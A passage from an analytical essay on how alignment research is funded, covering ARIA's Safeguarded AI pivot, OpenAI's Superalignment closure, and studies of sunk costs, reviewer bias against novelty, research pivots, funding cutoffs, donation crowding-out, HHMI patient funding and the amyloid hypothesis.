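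ARIA originally divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It reserved £18 million, about 31% of the total, for one non-profit that would develop the machine learning. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

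ARIA cancelled the competition just before applications closed. In an interview ARIA published about the decision, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought the leading companies' models would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple said he had not realised they could stop so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

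The table shows what happened to each part.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Guarantees for systems such as power grids | Wider range of uses, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar fields | Cybersecurity first; existing projects finish, but ARIA dropped the planned second call |

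*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, confirms the transfer of the £18 million. Its author, Nora Ammann, had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. She wrote that the tools were fully funded and that some money for applications was still unallocated. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page then advertised a cybersecurity competition that closed on 1 July. A later version of the page invites applications on a rolling basis and warns that ARIA may make no awards in a given round. The total remains £59 million, and the programme still ends in 2027.

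The programme's purpose changed more than its budget. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on helping society withstand AI-enabled attacks. One planned demonstration is a formally verified firewall, which could be very useful for protecting computers from attackers but does not directly align a powerful AI system's goals with its developers' intentions. As with reward modelling, the resources can remain in place while less of them goes to the original safety problem.

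### Did OpenAI and ARIA give up too easily?

OpenAI closed Superalignment less than a year into its four-year programme, contrary to the persistence claim. But sunk costs could not have protected the team much, because it had received hardly any of the promised computing power. Managers who break a pledge of future spending have nothing to write off. Unlike the nuclear plants in Arkes and Blumer's example, which were already under construction, Superalignment relied on an announced pledge and a budget that managers revised every quarter.

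OpenAI also did not say that the research had failed. The team broke up after a fight over control of the company, a long dispute about resources and the resignation of both leaders. Superalignment is therefore poor evidence that large programmes respond sensibly to disappointing results. It shows that a programme can lose its resources for reasons that have little to do with its results. Rules that make projects easier to end would not have prevented that.

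Whether closing the team was a mistake depends on what it would have achieved. Altman and Brockman could argue that researchers learn more by testing real models than by preparing for imaginary ones. But by August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest training run of one kind while it gathered more evidence of alignment, so the problem was evidently less remote than the company's treatment of the team had implied. Two more years of well-resourced work might have helped, though one paper and ten months of refused requests are too little evidence to tell.

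ARIA has a better case for stopping. Its leaders gave a reason, acted before they had awarded the £18 million and explained where the money went. The applicants lost a contract they had spent months preparing for, and the agency may find it harder to attract bidders next time, but paying for two years of work that the director expected to become redundant would have been worse. Dalrymple's surprise that he could stop also suggests that programmes can continue for a simpler reason than attachment to past spending. He was already running a selection process and had not thought of ending it until somebody asked.

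ARIA quickly redirected the unspent £18 million but let every existing application project run to its scheduled end, even though it no longer wanted the next stage. That might be escalation of commitment, but contracts and fairness to the researchers are simpler explanations, and cancelling a small project halfway may save very little. Either way, an announced programme seems to have almost no protection until contracts are signed.

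### Promises that make a problem look covered

A broken promise can still do harm if other people believed it. Suppose outside funders want 30 units of work on a problem and would pay for all of it themselves. A company promises 20 units, so they pay for only 10. If the company then delivers 2, the problem gets 12 units instead of the 30 it would have received without the promise.

In general, let the company promise *P* and deliver *D*, and let *r* be the fraction of the promise that others subtract from their own efforts. The promise reduces the total work on the problem when

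*r* > *D* / *P*.

If OpenAI delivered 1–2% of the same total from which it had promised 20%, *D* / *P* is between 0.05 and 0.1. The pledge would then have done more harm than good if it led others to hold back more than 5–10% of the promised amount. Any newcomers or donors that the pledge attracted would raise this threshold.

This may have happened, but no one has shown that it did. No funder is on record as rejecting a proposal because Superalignment would do the work. Philanthropic funders could hardly have matched a fifth of OpenAI's chips, so they had little to withhold on that scale. It is more plausible that the pledge discouraged researchers. A researcher might have decided against starting a group on scalable oversight because a famous company had promised far more than the group could ever raise. Applications to funders could provide evidence. If the number of proposals on the team's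 topics fell after July 2023 and recovered after May 2024, while the number on other topics did not follow this pattern, the pledge probably discouraged people. If proposals on the team's topics rose in both periods, that would suggest the pledge drew attention to the problem.

Publicly closing a programme can limit this damage, because other researchers learn that the problem is open again. A team that survives in name with a fraction of its promised resources is worse in this respect, as is a vague pledge that nobody withdraws. The dispute over Preparedness has the same disadvantage, because an outside group can't tell whether it would be duplicating OpenAI's overall assessment of catastrophic risk or filling a gap.

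ARIA provides the clearest documented case of someone stepping back because others seemed likely to do the work. Dalrymple dropped a plan to give a non-profit £18 million to develop machine learning for mathematical guarantees, because he expected the leading AI companies' models to acquire the same abilities. The companies' visible progress crowded out this smaller project, although they had promised nothing and taken none of its money. If Dalrymple's forecast is right, he made a good decision, since the £18 million now pays for tools that the companies might not have built. But the plan also required the non-profit to meet strong governance and security standards, and better models from the companies do not replace those.

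## Experiments on sunk costs and on judging new ideas

OpenAI and ARIA had several reasons for ending their programmes, so neither case isolates the effect of money already spent. Experimenters can isolate it by giving similar people the same decision and telling only some of them about a past investment. They can also test whether reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, which would help explain why small agendas stay small.

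### Staw's divided budget

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment on escalation of commitment. Staw asked 240 business students to manage research and development money at a company with falling income. Half chose whether to give $10 million to the consumer or industrial products division, while the other half learned that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

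Students who had chosen a division that then failed gave it about $13 million of the new money. When someone else had made the choice, students gave the failed division a little over $9 million, about as much as students gave to divisions that had recovered. Being responsible for the failed choice raised the allocation by nearly $4 million, almost a fifth of the budget. The task is closer to a grantmaker's choice than those in most later experiments, because the budget was fixed and any money given to one division was lost to the other.

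Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 365 people. Participants gave more to products that were doing well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, so a large effect should have been easy to see. But Staw had asked students to justify their first choice briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. Grantmakers usually write such justifications, so Staw's version may be closer to their work.

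Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had already found no escalation among people whose own choice had failed. Some cut the failing division's share, and others split the money about evenly. By contrast, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. The effect may be real under some conditions, but Staw's figure of a fifth of the budget is a poor guide to its usual size.

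Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, also doubt that responsibility causes escalation. People who choose a project usually prefer it to the alternative, while people who inherit one may have preferred the other. Suppose everyone gives $13 million to the division they prefer and $7 million to the one they don't. Those who made the first choice will give their division $13 million. If half of the others inherit the division they would have rejected, the others will give their inherited divisions an average of $10 million. The $3 million gap appears even though nobody is defending a past decision.

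In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had inherited a project but liked it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. Responsibility for the original choice had no further effect once the researchers accounted for preferences. This weakens one test of the persistence claim, which is whether managers protect projects they chose and cut equally promising ones they inherited. Managers who do this may have believed in their own projects more from the start. The finding also means that if Anthropic replaced every manager who backed interpretability with someone who liked the agenda as much, little might change. Whether the successors would be wrong to continue depends on how well they update their beliefs when results come in.

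### Theatre tickets and a doomed aircraft

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending without varying who had made the choice. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to a university theatre's ticket window. Each buyer paid the normal $15 or received a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7, which the seller described as a promotion. They left out six people who were buying as couples, then counted the ticket stubs after every play.

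| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

All three groups could see the same plays at no further cost, yet those who had paid full price used about 25% more tickets in the first half of the season. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences were barely significant on a one-sided test, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one. In a much larger field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) varied what households paid for a water purifier and found no effect on how much they used it.

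Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, distinguish utilisation decisions, about how often to use something already bought, from progress decisions, about whether to pay more to finish a project. Funders of alignment research face progress decisions. The effect of past spending fades with time in utilisation decisions, as it did at the theatre, but this doesn't show that a funder's attachment to a research programme will fade too.

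Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on an aircraft invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival launched a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would still have spent the last $1 million to finish the project. When the project had not yet begun, only 10 of 60 (17%) would have spent the $1 million to start it.

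Some of that gap may be sensible, because $1 million buys the last part of a $10 million aircraft in the first version, while in the second it buys a whole aircraft that cost only $1 million and may be much worse. Arkes and Blumer therefore tried a version in which starting the project cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but that aircraft cost ten times as much to finish. No version removed the past spending while keeping both the remaining cost and the finished product the same. Roth and colleagues cite other researchers who think studies have often confused sunk costs with a wish to complete what is nearly done.

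Students who had already spent the money also put the aircraft's chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% for those who had not. If funders react in the same way, past spending may bias their forecasts. A grantmaker could sincerely say that past spending played no part in a renewal, and support this with an expected-value calculation, even though past spending had raised the probability of success used in that calculation.

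The sunk cost effect also appeared when the project wasn't the students' own. When the story described another company's aircraft instead of asking students to imagine they ran the airline, 64% would have finished it and 5% would have started it. The 64% was lower than the 85% in the original version, which suggests that personal involvement matters, but a similar change to a story about ski trips made no difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion. Economics students who had recently studied sunk costs did no better than psychology students. About a third of each group preferred the more expensive ski trip to the one they expected to enjoy more.

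### When people have something to lose

Most of these participants were making decisions about imaginary money. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which people worked at a task to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a better one. There was no uncertainty about which ticket was better, so keeping the worse one was a clear mistake. Most people swapped, but 23% did not. Roughly a third of this effect came from people's tendency to overvalue whatever they own, which leaves perhaps 15% of participants responding to the effort they had put in.

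Friedman and colleagues (2007) found an even smaller effect in a computer game where players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage. In *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral gave the same people both traditional hypothetical scenarios and a task that measured their actual behaviour. The participants showed the usual effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where having spent more made them less willing to continue.

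The reversal is a serious problem for applying the older studies to funders. People may say they would finish a doomed aircraft because that sounds like what a determined executive would do, and then behave differently when they have to pay. But real money does not always remove the effect. Białek and colleagues cite evidence of it in online penny auctions, where every bidder pays but only one wins the product. Research also takes years of its participants' time, and earlier findings on sunk costs were less consistent for time than for money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to re-examine those findings in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*.

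### What makes escalation more likely

Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the effect of past spending from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that the effect exists. It was particularly strong among students and young people and weaker among older adults, so laboratory studies probably exaggerate it for experienced funders. Studying economics did not reliably reduce it.

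In experiments, whether professionals showed the sunk-cost effect depended on what they were asked to decide. Bank employees showed it when asked about a holiday they had already paid for. But Garland and colleagues (1990) found no effect among people making decisions in a field they knew, and in another study accountants and MBA students made better decisions about a property project than psychology students did. An experienced grantmaker might therefore ignore past spending when judging familiar work but be influenced by it when judging an agenda they don't understand well.

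*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, examined what besides past spending makes people persist with failing projects. People persisted more when they were personally responsible, when their self-image was threatened, when the project was close to completion, and when they had stated a preference for the original choice, but public scrutiny mattered little. Amodei has publicly predicted what interpretability will achieve by 2027. These findings suggest that having argued for the agenda may do more to keep him committed to it than having an audience.

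People escalated less when they had information about opportunity costs, meaning what else the money could do. If nobody compares a programme with other uses of its money, as the crowding-out argument supposes, managers may persist even without a strong attachment to what they have spent.

Ambiguous results also encourage escalation. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others received ambiguous feedback. Everyone then received bad news, and only the people whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous increased their spending. Alignment research produces a lot of ambiguous feedback, such as the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders. Theoretical agendas often have even less evidence to guide them, so this finding applies to small neglected programmes at least as much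 as to interpretability.

Persisting can also be reasonable when it is unclear whether a method works, since another year may settle the question. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's participants were therefore not necessarily irrational to spend more. Most experiments on progress decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason, because participants know less about the project than the experimenter does.

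Funders often decide in groups and renew grants several times. *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* reports an experiment in which three-person groups gave more to a failing course of action than individuals did, but only after a series of decisions. A committee on its fourth renewal may therefore be more likely to overfund a failing programme than a single grantmaker on a first renewal. However, the experiment's groups were made up of strangers and lacked the specialists who might object in a real committee.

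In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that managers who had persisted with a failing project handled the next one differently from managers who had abandoned a promising one. Grantmakers in AI safety rarely discover that an agenda they abandoned was promising, because abandoned agendas stop producing results.

### Reviewers and unfamiliar proposals

Attachment to past spending can explain only why a large programme keeps its funding. A small agenda that has never had a grant faces a different obstacle if reviewers mark down ideas for being new.

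Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school that drew 150 short proposals for research on a disease of the hormone system. They randomly assigned the proposals to 142 medical researchers, who completed 2,130 reviews, about 14 per proposal. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, so an applicant's reputation could not influence the scores.

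Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. They calculated what fraction of all the possible pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in earlier research. A proposal that linked the disease to a process nobody had connected with it would score higher than one that linked it to a well-studied hormone.

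Highly novel proposals received lower scores. An earlier version of the paper estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. If a penalty of this size applied in the Alignment Project's first round, where at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, a proposal that deserved to rank at the 95th percentile would drop to about the 90th and lose its grant. A proposal at the 99th percentile would still be funded, so the penalty would mostly harm good novel proposals near the cut-off.

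Reviewers may be right to give novel proposals lower scores, because new combinations of ideas may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for a proposal's underlying quality in several ways, and doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. But they could not compare the scores with what each proposal would have achieved, because most of the proposals never received funding.

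Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which the researchers measured by comparing keywords in the proposals with those in each reviewer's publications. Experts protecting their field would be expected to be more lenient. These reviewers were harsher probably because specialists notice more of the problems. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, people also rated the areas they knew, so embedded agency may have ranked low partly because its raters understood its difficulties, rather than because evaluation researchers were generous to their own subject.

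A newer pair of experiments suggests that letting reviewers see one another's opinions tends to lower their scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, recruited 369 reviewers to score 97 projects in two medical grant competitions. After the reviewers had scored the projects, the researchers showed them other scores, randomly varied to be higher or lower, and let them revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If an agenda had one enthusiast and several sceptics, the enthusiast would probably lower their score by more than the sceptics raised theirs, even before anyone averaged the scores.

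Reviewers do not always dislike novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that papers citing unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted. The study was observational, so those papers may simply have been better. An unusual idea is also easier to accept once it has produced a result. Researchers with small alignment agendas mostly seek funding before they have results, so the grant experiments are the better comparison.

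The penalty for new ideas could be larger in alignment than in medicine, because a medical reviewer can compare an idea with decades of experiments, while an alignment reviewer has less to check it against and may favour what is familiar. It could also be smaller, because alignment funders know most applicants and some search for neglected work.

Neglected work is also not always novel. Agent foundations has been around for more than a decade, and a new proposal in it might combine only ideas that its few researchers have already combined many times. It could score lower on Boudreau and colleagues' measure of novelty than a large company's proposal to use interpretability on a new task. The experiment is therefore more relevant to AE Studio's attempts to bring neuroscience into alignment than to agent foundations, whose proposals are more likely to suffer because reviewers know the field's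 past disappointments.

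## Natural experiments in other sciences

Experiments on grant reviewers and business students last for hours or weeks, while a research agenda can last for decades. To study longer effects, economists look for natural experiments, in which an accident or an administrative rule affects some people but not similar others. The most useful ones here come from medicine and charitable giving. Whether their results carry over depends on how closely alignment research resembles those fields in size, age, growth and how soon researchers learn whether they were right.

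### When a leading scientist dies

If eminent researchers keep others out of their subjects, outsiders should move in after those researchers die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 prominent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the five years before death, Azoulay et al. grouped the papers most similar in content into a small subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others, built in the same way around living prominent scientists who had published in the same journals and years.

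After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, which could be chance. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, and was concentrated in papers that other scientists later cited heavily.

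| Citation rank of papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---:|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. After the star died, outsiders' output rose by about 18% in subfields whose star had received more NIH money than the median, and by about 1% in the rest. Surviving collaborators may have been more effective at keeping outsiders away. Among the most cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served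 on funding panels, but did not increase where more had. This is only a correlation, and relatively few subfields had well-placed collaborators.

These results give some support to the persistence claim, since the subfields that grew most after a death were those where the star's work had been losing momentum. They also support the rivalry claim for researchers' time, because the newcomers' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The high citation counts only weakly support the value claim, because nobody knows what those other subfields lost. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society gained.

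The subfields averaged about 77 papers at the time of the death, so they were similar in size to a small alignment agenda. But they drew on a huge profession, as US medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members by 2015. Alignment also has a large pool of potential entrants, since most safety papers at the main conferences already come from outside the dedicated organisations. However, few of those people know the mathematics needed for agent foundations.

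Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, and outsiders to enter more easily where people work alone. Interpretability research on the largest models resembles the first kind of field, and agent foundations resembles the second. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that gatekeeping can help a new field by letting people build on shared methods, which would matter for most alignment agendas because they are young.

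Alignment groups have also lost leaders. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Christiano left ARC. Researchers could repeat the test by counting papers on these leaders' topics by people who had never worked with them. However, the departures were less sudden than a death and more closely tied to events in the field.

### The cost of changing topic

If a large programme shrank, some of its researchers would have to learn a new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how such moves turn out in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in their recent work, and counted less overlap as a larger pivot. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers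 furthest from it.

Researchers who change topic may be less able, or their old subject may have been going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined outside shocks, including retractions of other people's papers and the Covid-19 pandemic, and found the penalty there too. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought the work had paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards.

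The penalty makes moving researchers between agendas less attractive but does not necessarily rule it out. In the earlier example with 90 researchers in agenda A and 10 in agenda B, the next researcher was worth 26 times as much in B. If someone who moves is only 30% as productive as the people already there (roughly the ratio of 2.2% to 7.4%), that advantage falls to about 8 times. In the version where A approached its ceiling more slowly, the advantage falls from about 4 times to about 1.3, and any further loss could make the move a mistake.

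*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who change discipline face a penalty even at admission to PhD programmes, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Suggestive evidence indicates that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three-quarters of the admission penalty. Courses such as MATS could help newcomers get such recommendations, but only in agendas that have mentors.

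Staying with a topic can also reduce a researcher's funding. Political tension between the United States and China made it harder for American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to get funding. According to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding than those who moved, although moving was associated with fewer citations. Changing topics can therefore benefit a researcher financially while making the work less influential, at least for a while.

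Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction by studying their responses to NIH invitations for applications on particular topics. Scientists were much more likely to respond when the topic was close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to a draft abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

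That amount is probably too high for a mathematician who needs no laboratory. But Myers measured expected funding, so an applicant's chance of winning matters as well as the size of the grant. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000, and at most 7.5% of applicants received one. An average applicant could therefore expect less than £34,000, which is a weak reason to learn a new subject. A funder who wants to move people into a neglected agenda might do better to promise money to a few than to offer hundreds a small chance. Redirection may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

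These studies count against the persistence claim, since researchers who stay in a large programme may be avoiding a real loss rather than staying because of what they have already invested. They also weaken the rivalry claim, because money can move from a large programme to a small agenda without the researchers following. Switching may be easier in alignment than in biomedicine, because the field is only a few years old and newcomers have less to learn. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, thought its skills transferred well, although it was considering other practical work rather than mathematical theory.

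### Just above and just below a funding line

The Dutch research council ranks applicants for early-career grants worth €250,000 and funds everyone above a fixed cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the grant. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this comparison to study the tendency of past success to bring further success.

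| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the applicants who narrowly won the first grant went on to win about €180,000 more from large grant competitions than those who narrowly lost, not counting the first grant. But they did not publish more, and other scientists did not cite them more.

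Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. About a quarter of the losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one. If 59% of losers had applied instead of 40%, and the extra applicants had done equally well, about 15% of losers would have won instead of 10%. That accounts for nearly a third of the gap. The rest may be due to reviewers' respect for an earlier award, or to the time and money winners had to prepare a better proposal.

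A later study led by Vincent Traag covered more than 109,000 applications to six funders. Most of the advantage early winners had reflected differences between the applicants, although the Luxembourg funder FNR summarises the result as a strong advantage for early winners. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers obtained a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier winners applied more often but did not reliably receive better review scores. The original Dutch estimate may therefore be unusually large.

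Bol and colleagues' findings support part of the persistence claim, because money kept going to people who already had it, even though their results weren't measurably different from other applicants'. This can happen even if nobody is attached to past spending. An agenda could lose its researchers in the same way if the unlucky ones gave up after one rejection.

The results are less favourable to the value claim. If the grant made no difference to publications or citations, giving it to an applicant who narrowly missed out would probably have made little difference either. However, many of these Dutch applicants stayed in academia, where they could continue their research. An independent alignment researcher may have no other income, so a rejection could end their work.

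The rivalry claim holds within a single Dutch competition, where funding one applicant means rejecting another. Small alignment competitions such as grantmaking.ai, which left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded, work the same way. But Dutch applicants face a mature funding system, while the listed AI safety funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. A good researcher rejected by one safety funder may soon have others to apply to, unless the first rejection has already discouraged them from applying.

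### Grants that replace other donations

A large grant may lead other donors to conclude that a charity no longer needs them. This effect is hard to measure because some events increase both grants and donations. After a hurricane, for example, governments and donors both give more to the same charities, so grants can seem to attract donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to correct for this with statistical methods that separate changes in grants from changes in the need for help. They used the tax returns of 8,062 US social-service charities from 1985 to 2002.

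A $1,000 government grant reduced private donations to the charity that received it by $727. Donations fell because the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which lost it $772. If fundraising had stayed the same, donors would have given $45 more. Including the grant and the savings on fundraising, the charity was $410 better off.

This crowding out happened within the charity that received the grant, so it does not show that small charities lose when a large one gains. Small charities could even benefit, because if a large alignment organisation stops asking other donors for money after a big grant, those donors have more to give elsewhere. A small group could also weaken itself in the same way, by neglecting its other supporters after winning a grant.

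The effect also differs between countries. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports crowding out of close to 100% in Canada, but the opposite in Britain. The British study used more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants. Citizens' panels sometimes funded a charity with a slightly lower score than one they rejected, so similar charities could be compared. A grant raised the charity's total income, and the data pointed to crowding in, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. A grant may reassure other donors that a charity is good, and small alignment groups have the most to gain from this.

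Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, came closer to testing the rivalry claim by studying deadly tornadoes in the United States. Households in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more for each death. If donors had a fixed amount to give, charities in those households' own areas should have lost money, but Deryugina and Marx found no sign of this. Estimates in an earlier version of the paper ruled out a substitution rate above 16%, so at most about 16 cents of each extra dollar came at the expense of those charities.

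There is also evidence that causes do compete. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8%. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how much of each extra dollar to the Red Cross came from political giving. Some donors may also have only postponed their political gifts until after the six weeks.

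These studies are evidence against the assumption that a dollar for one cause must come from another. They are weaker evidence about alignment, where a few foundations provide most of the philanthropic money and allocate it months in advance. A household that hears about a tornado can give more by spending less on something else, but a foundation with a fixed annual budget can't. Coefficient Giving's budget, however, has been growing quickly enough for it to behave more like the households.

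### Patient funding for biologists

The strongest evidence against cutting disappointing programmes comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity. It funds selected biologists for long terms (five years in the mid-1990s), lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. A standard NIH grant usually covers a defined project for a shorter period, and renewal depends more on steady results.

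Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The investigators were appointed from 1993 to 1995, according to Slate, and MIT News identifies the alternative as the NIH's standard R01 grants. After adjusting for differences in the scientists' records, Azoulay and his colleagues estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by 39% and the number of papers in the most cited 1% by 97%. The Howard Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If patient funding encourages people to take risks, it should produce more failures as well as more successes.

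Suppose a safe project is certain to produce a result worth 1, while a risky one has a 20% chance of a result worth 10 but will have no results before its fifth year. With five years of funding, the risky project is worth 2 on average. If a third-year review ends every project without results, the risky project is worth nothing, and a sensible researcher will choose the safe one. A strict stopping rule can therefore change which projects people start, as well as which ones they finish.

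The 97% figure may exaggerate the benefit. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is suspiciously large and the scheme is unlikely to work beyond a small elite. Azoulay is also unsure whether it would. The charity may have recognised promise that did not yet show in a scientist's record. It also funded its investigators generously, so patience was not the only difference between the groups.

The comparison with Howard Hughes investigators counts against the part of the persistence claim that says continued support after poor results is evidence of a mistake. But it is a better argument for patience with people than with programmes, because the investigators could abandon a bad idea without losing their funding. MIRI's donors and Google DeepMind gave their researchers similar freedom.

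The Howard Hughes evidence also supports the case for neglected theory. Alice, Wentworth's imaginary newcomer, leaves a hard problem because she has nothing to show after a few months, and five years of secure funding might have kept her on it. But the Howard Hughes scientists were already accomplished, and they worked in a mature field where they could learn from experiments within a few years that an idea was wrong. An alignment theorist may get no such correction and could spend the five years pursuing a mistaken idea.

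### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is probably the best-known recent case of scientists accusing a dominant programme of crowding out its rivals. It has no comparison group, because there is no second field where a different idea became dominant. People with the disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta between their brain cells. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that a build-up of amyloid starts the disease and that the other damage follows. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause early-onset Alzheimer's, which gave their proposal strong support.

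In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published interviews in STAT with more than two dozen scientists who had pursued other explanations for Alzheimer's disease, including infections. They said that for decades, believers in amyloid had influenced which papers top journals accepted and who got grants and tenure. Their complaint resembles what Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found about well-placed collaborators, but scientists whose proposals failed are not neutral about the reasons.

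The funding figures partly support the accusation. In a 2022 investigation for Science, Charles Piller reported that the NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned amyloid, about half of its Alzheimer's funding. This total overstates spending on the amyloid hypothesis itself, because it would include a project on inflammation that also measured amyloid. The NIH's budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias had also grown roughly fivefold since 2015, so by 2022 the half that did not mention amyloid was more than twice the whole 2015 budget.

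The rivalry claim is therefore much more plausible for the years before 2015, when the budget was small and a grant for amyloid could easily displace another proposal. Rival approaches have since gained funding alongside amyloid research. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 138 drugs in clinical trials at the start of 2025, aimed at 15 disease processes. But the larger budget in 2020 did not help anyone who had left the field in 2005 after repeated rejections.

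Piller's investigation also raised doubts about a prominent 2006 paper in Nature on one form of amyloid, and the journal retracted the paper in 2024. It had influenced other researchers for years, although the genetic evidence did not depend on it.

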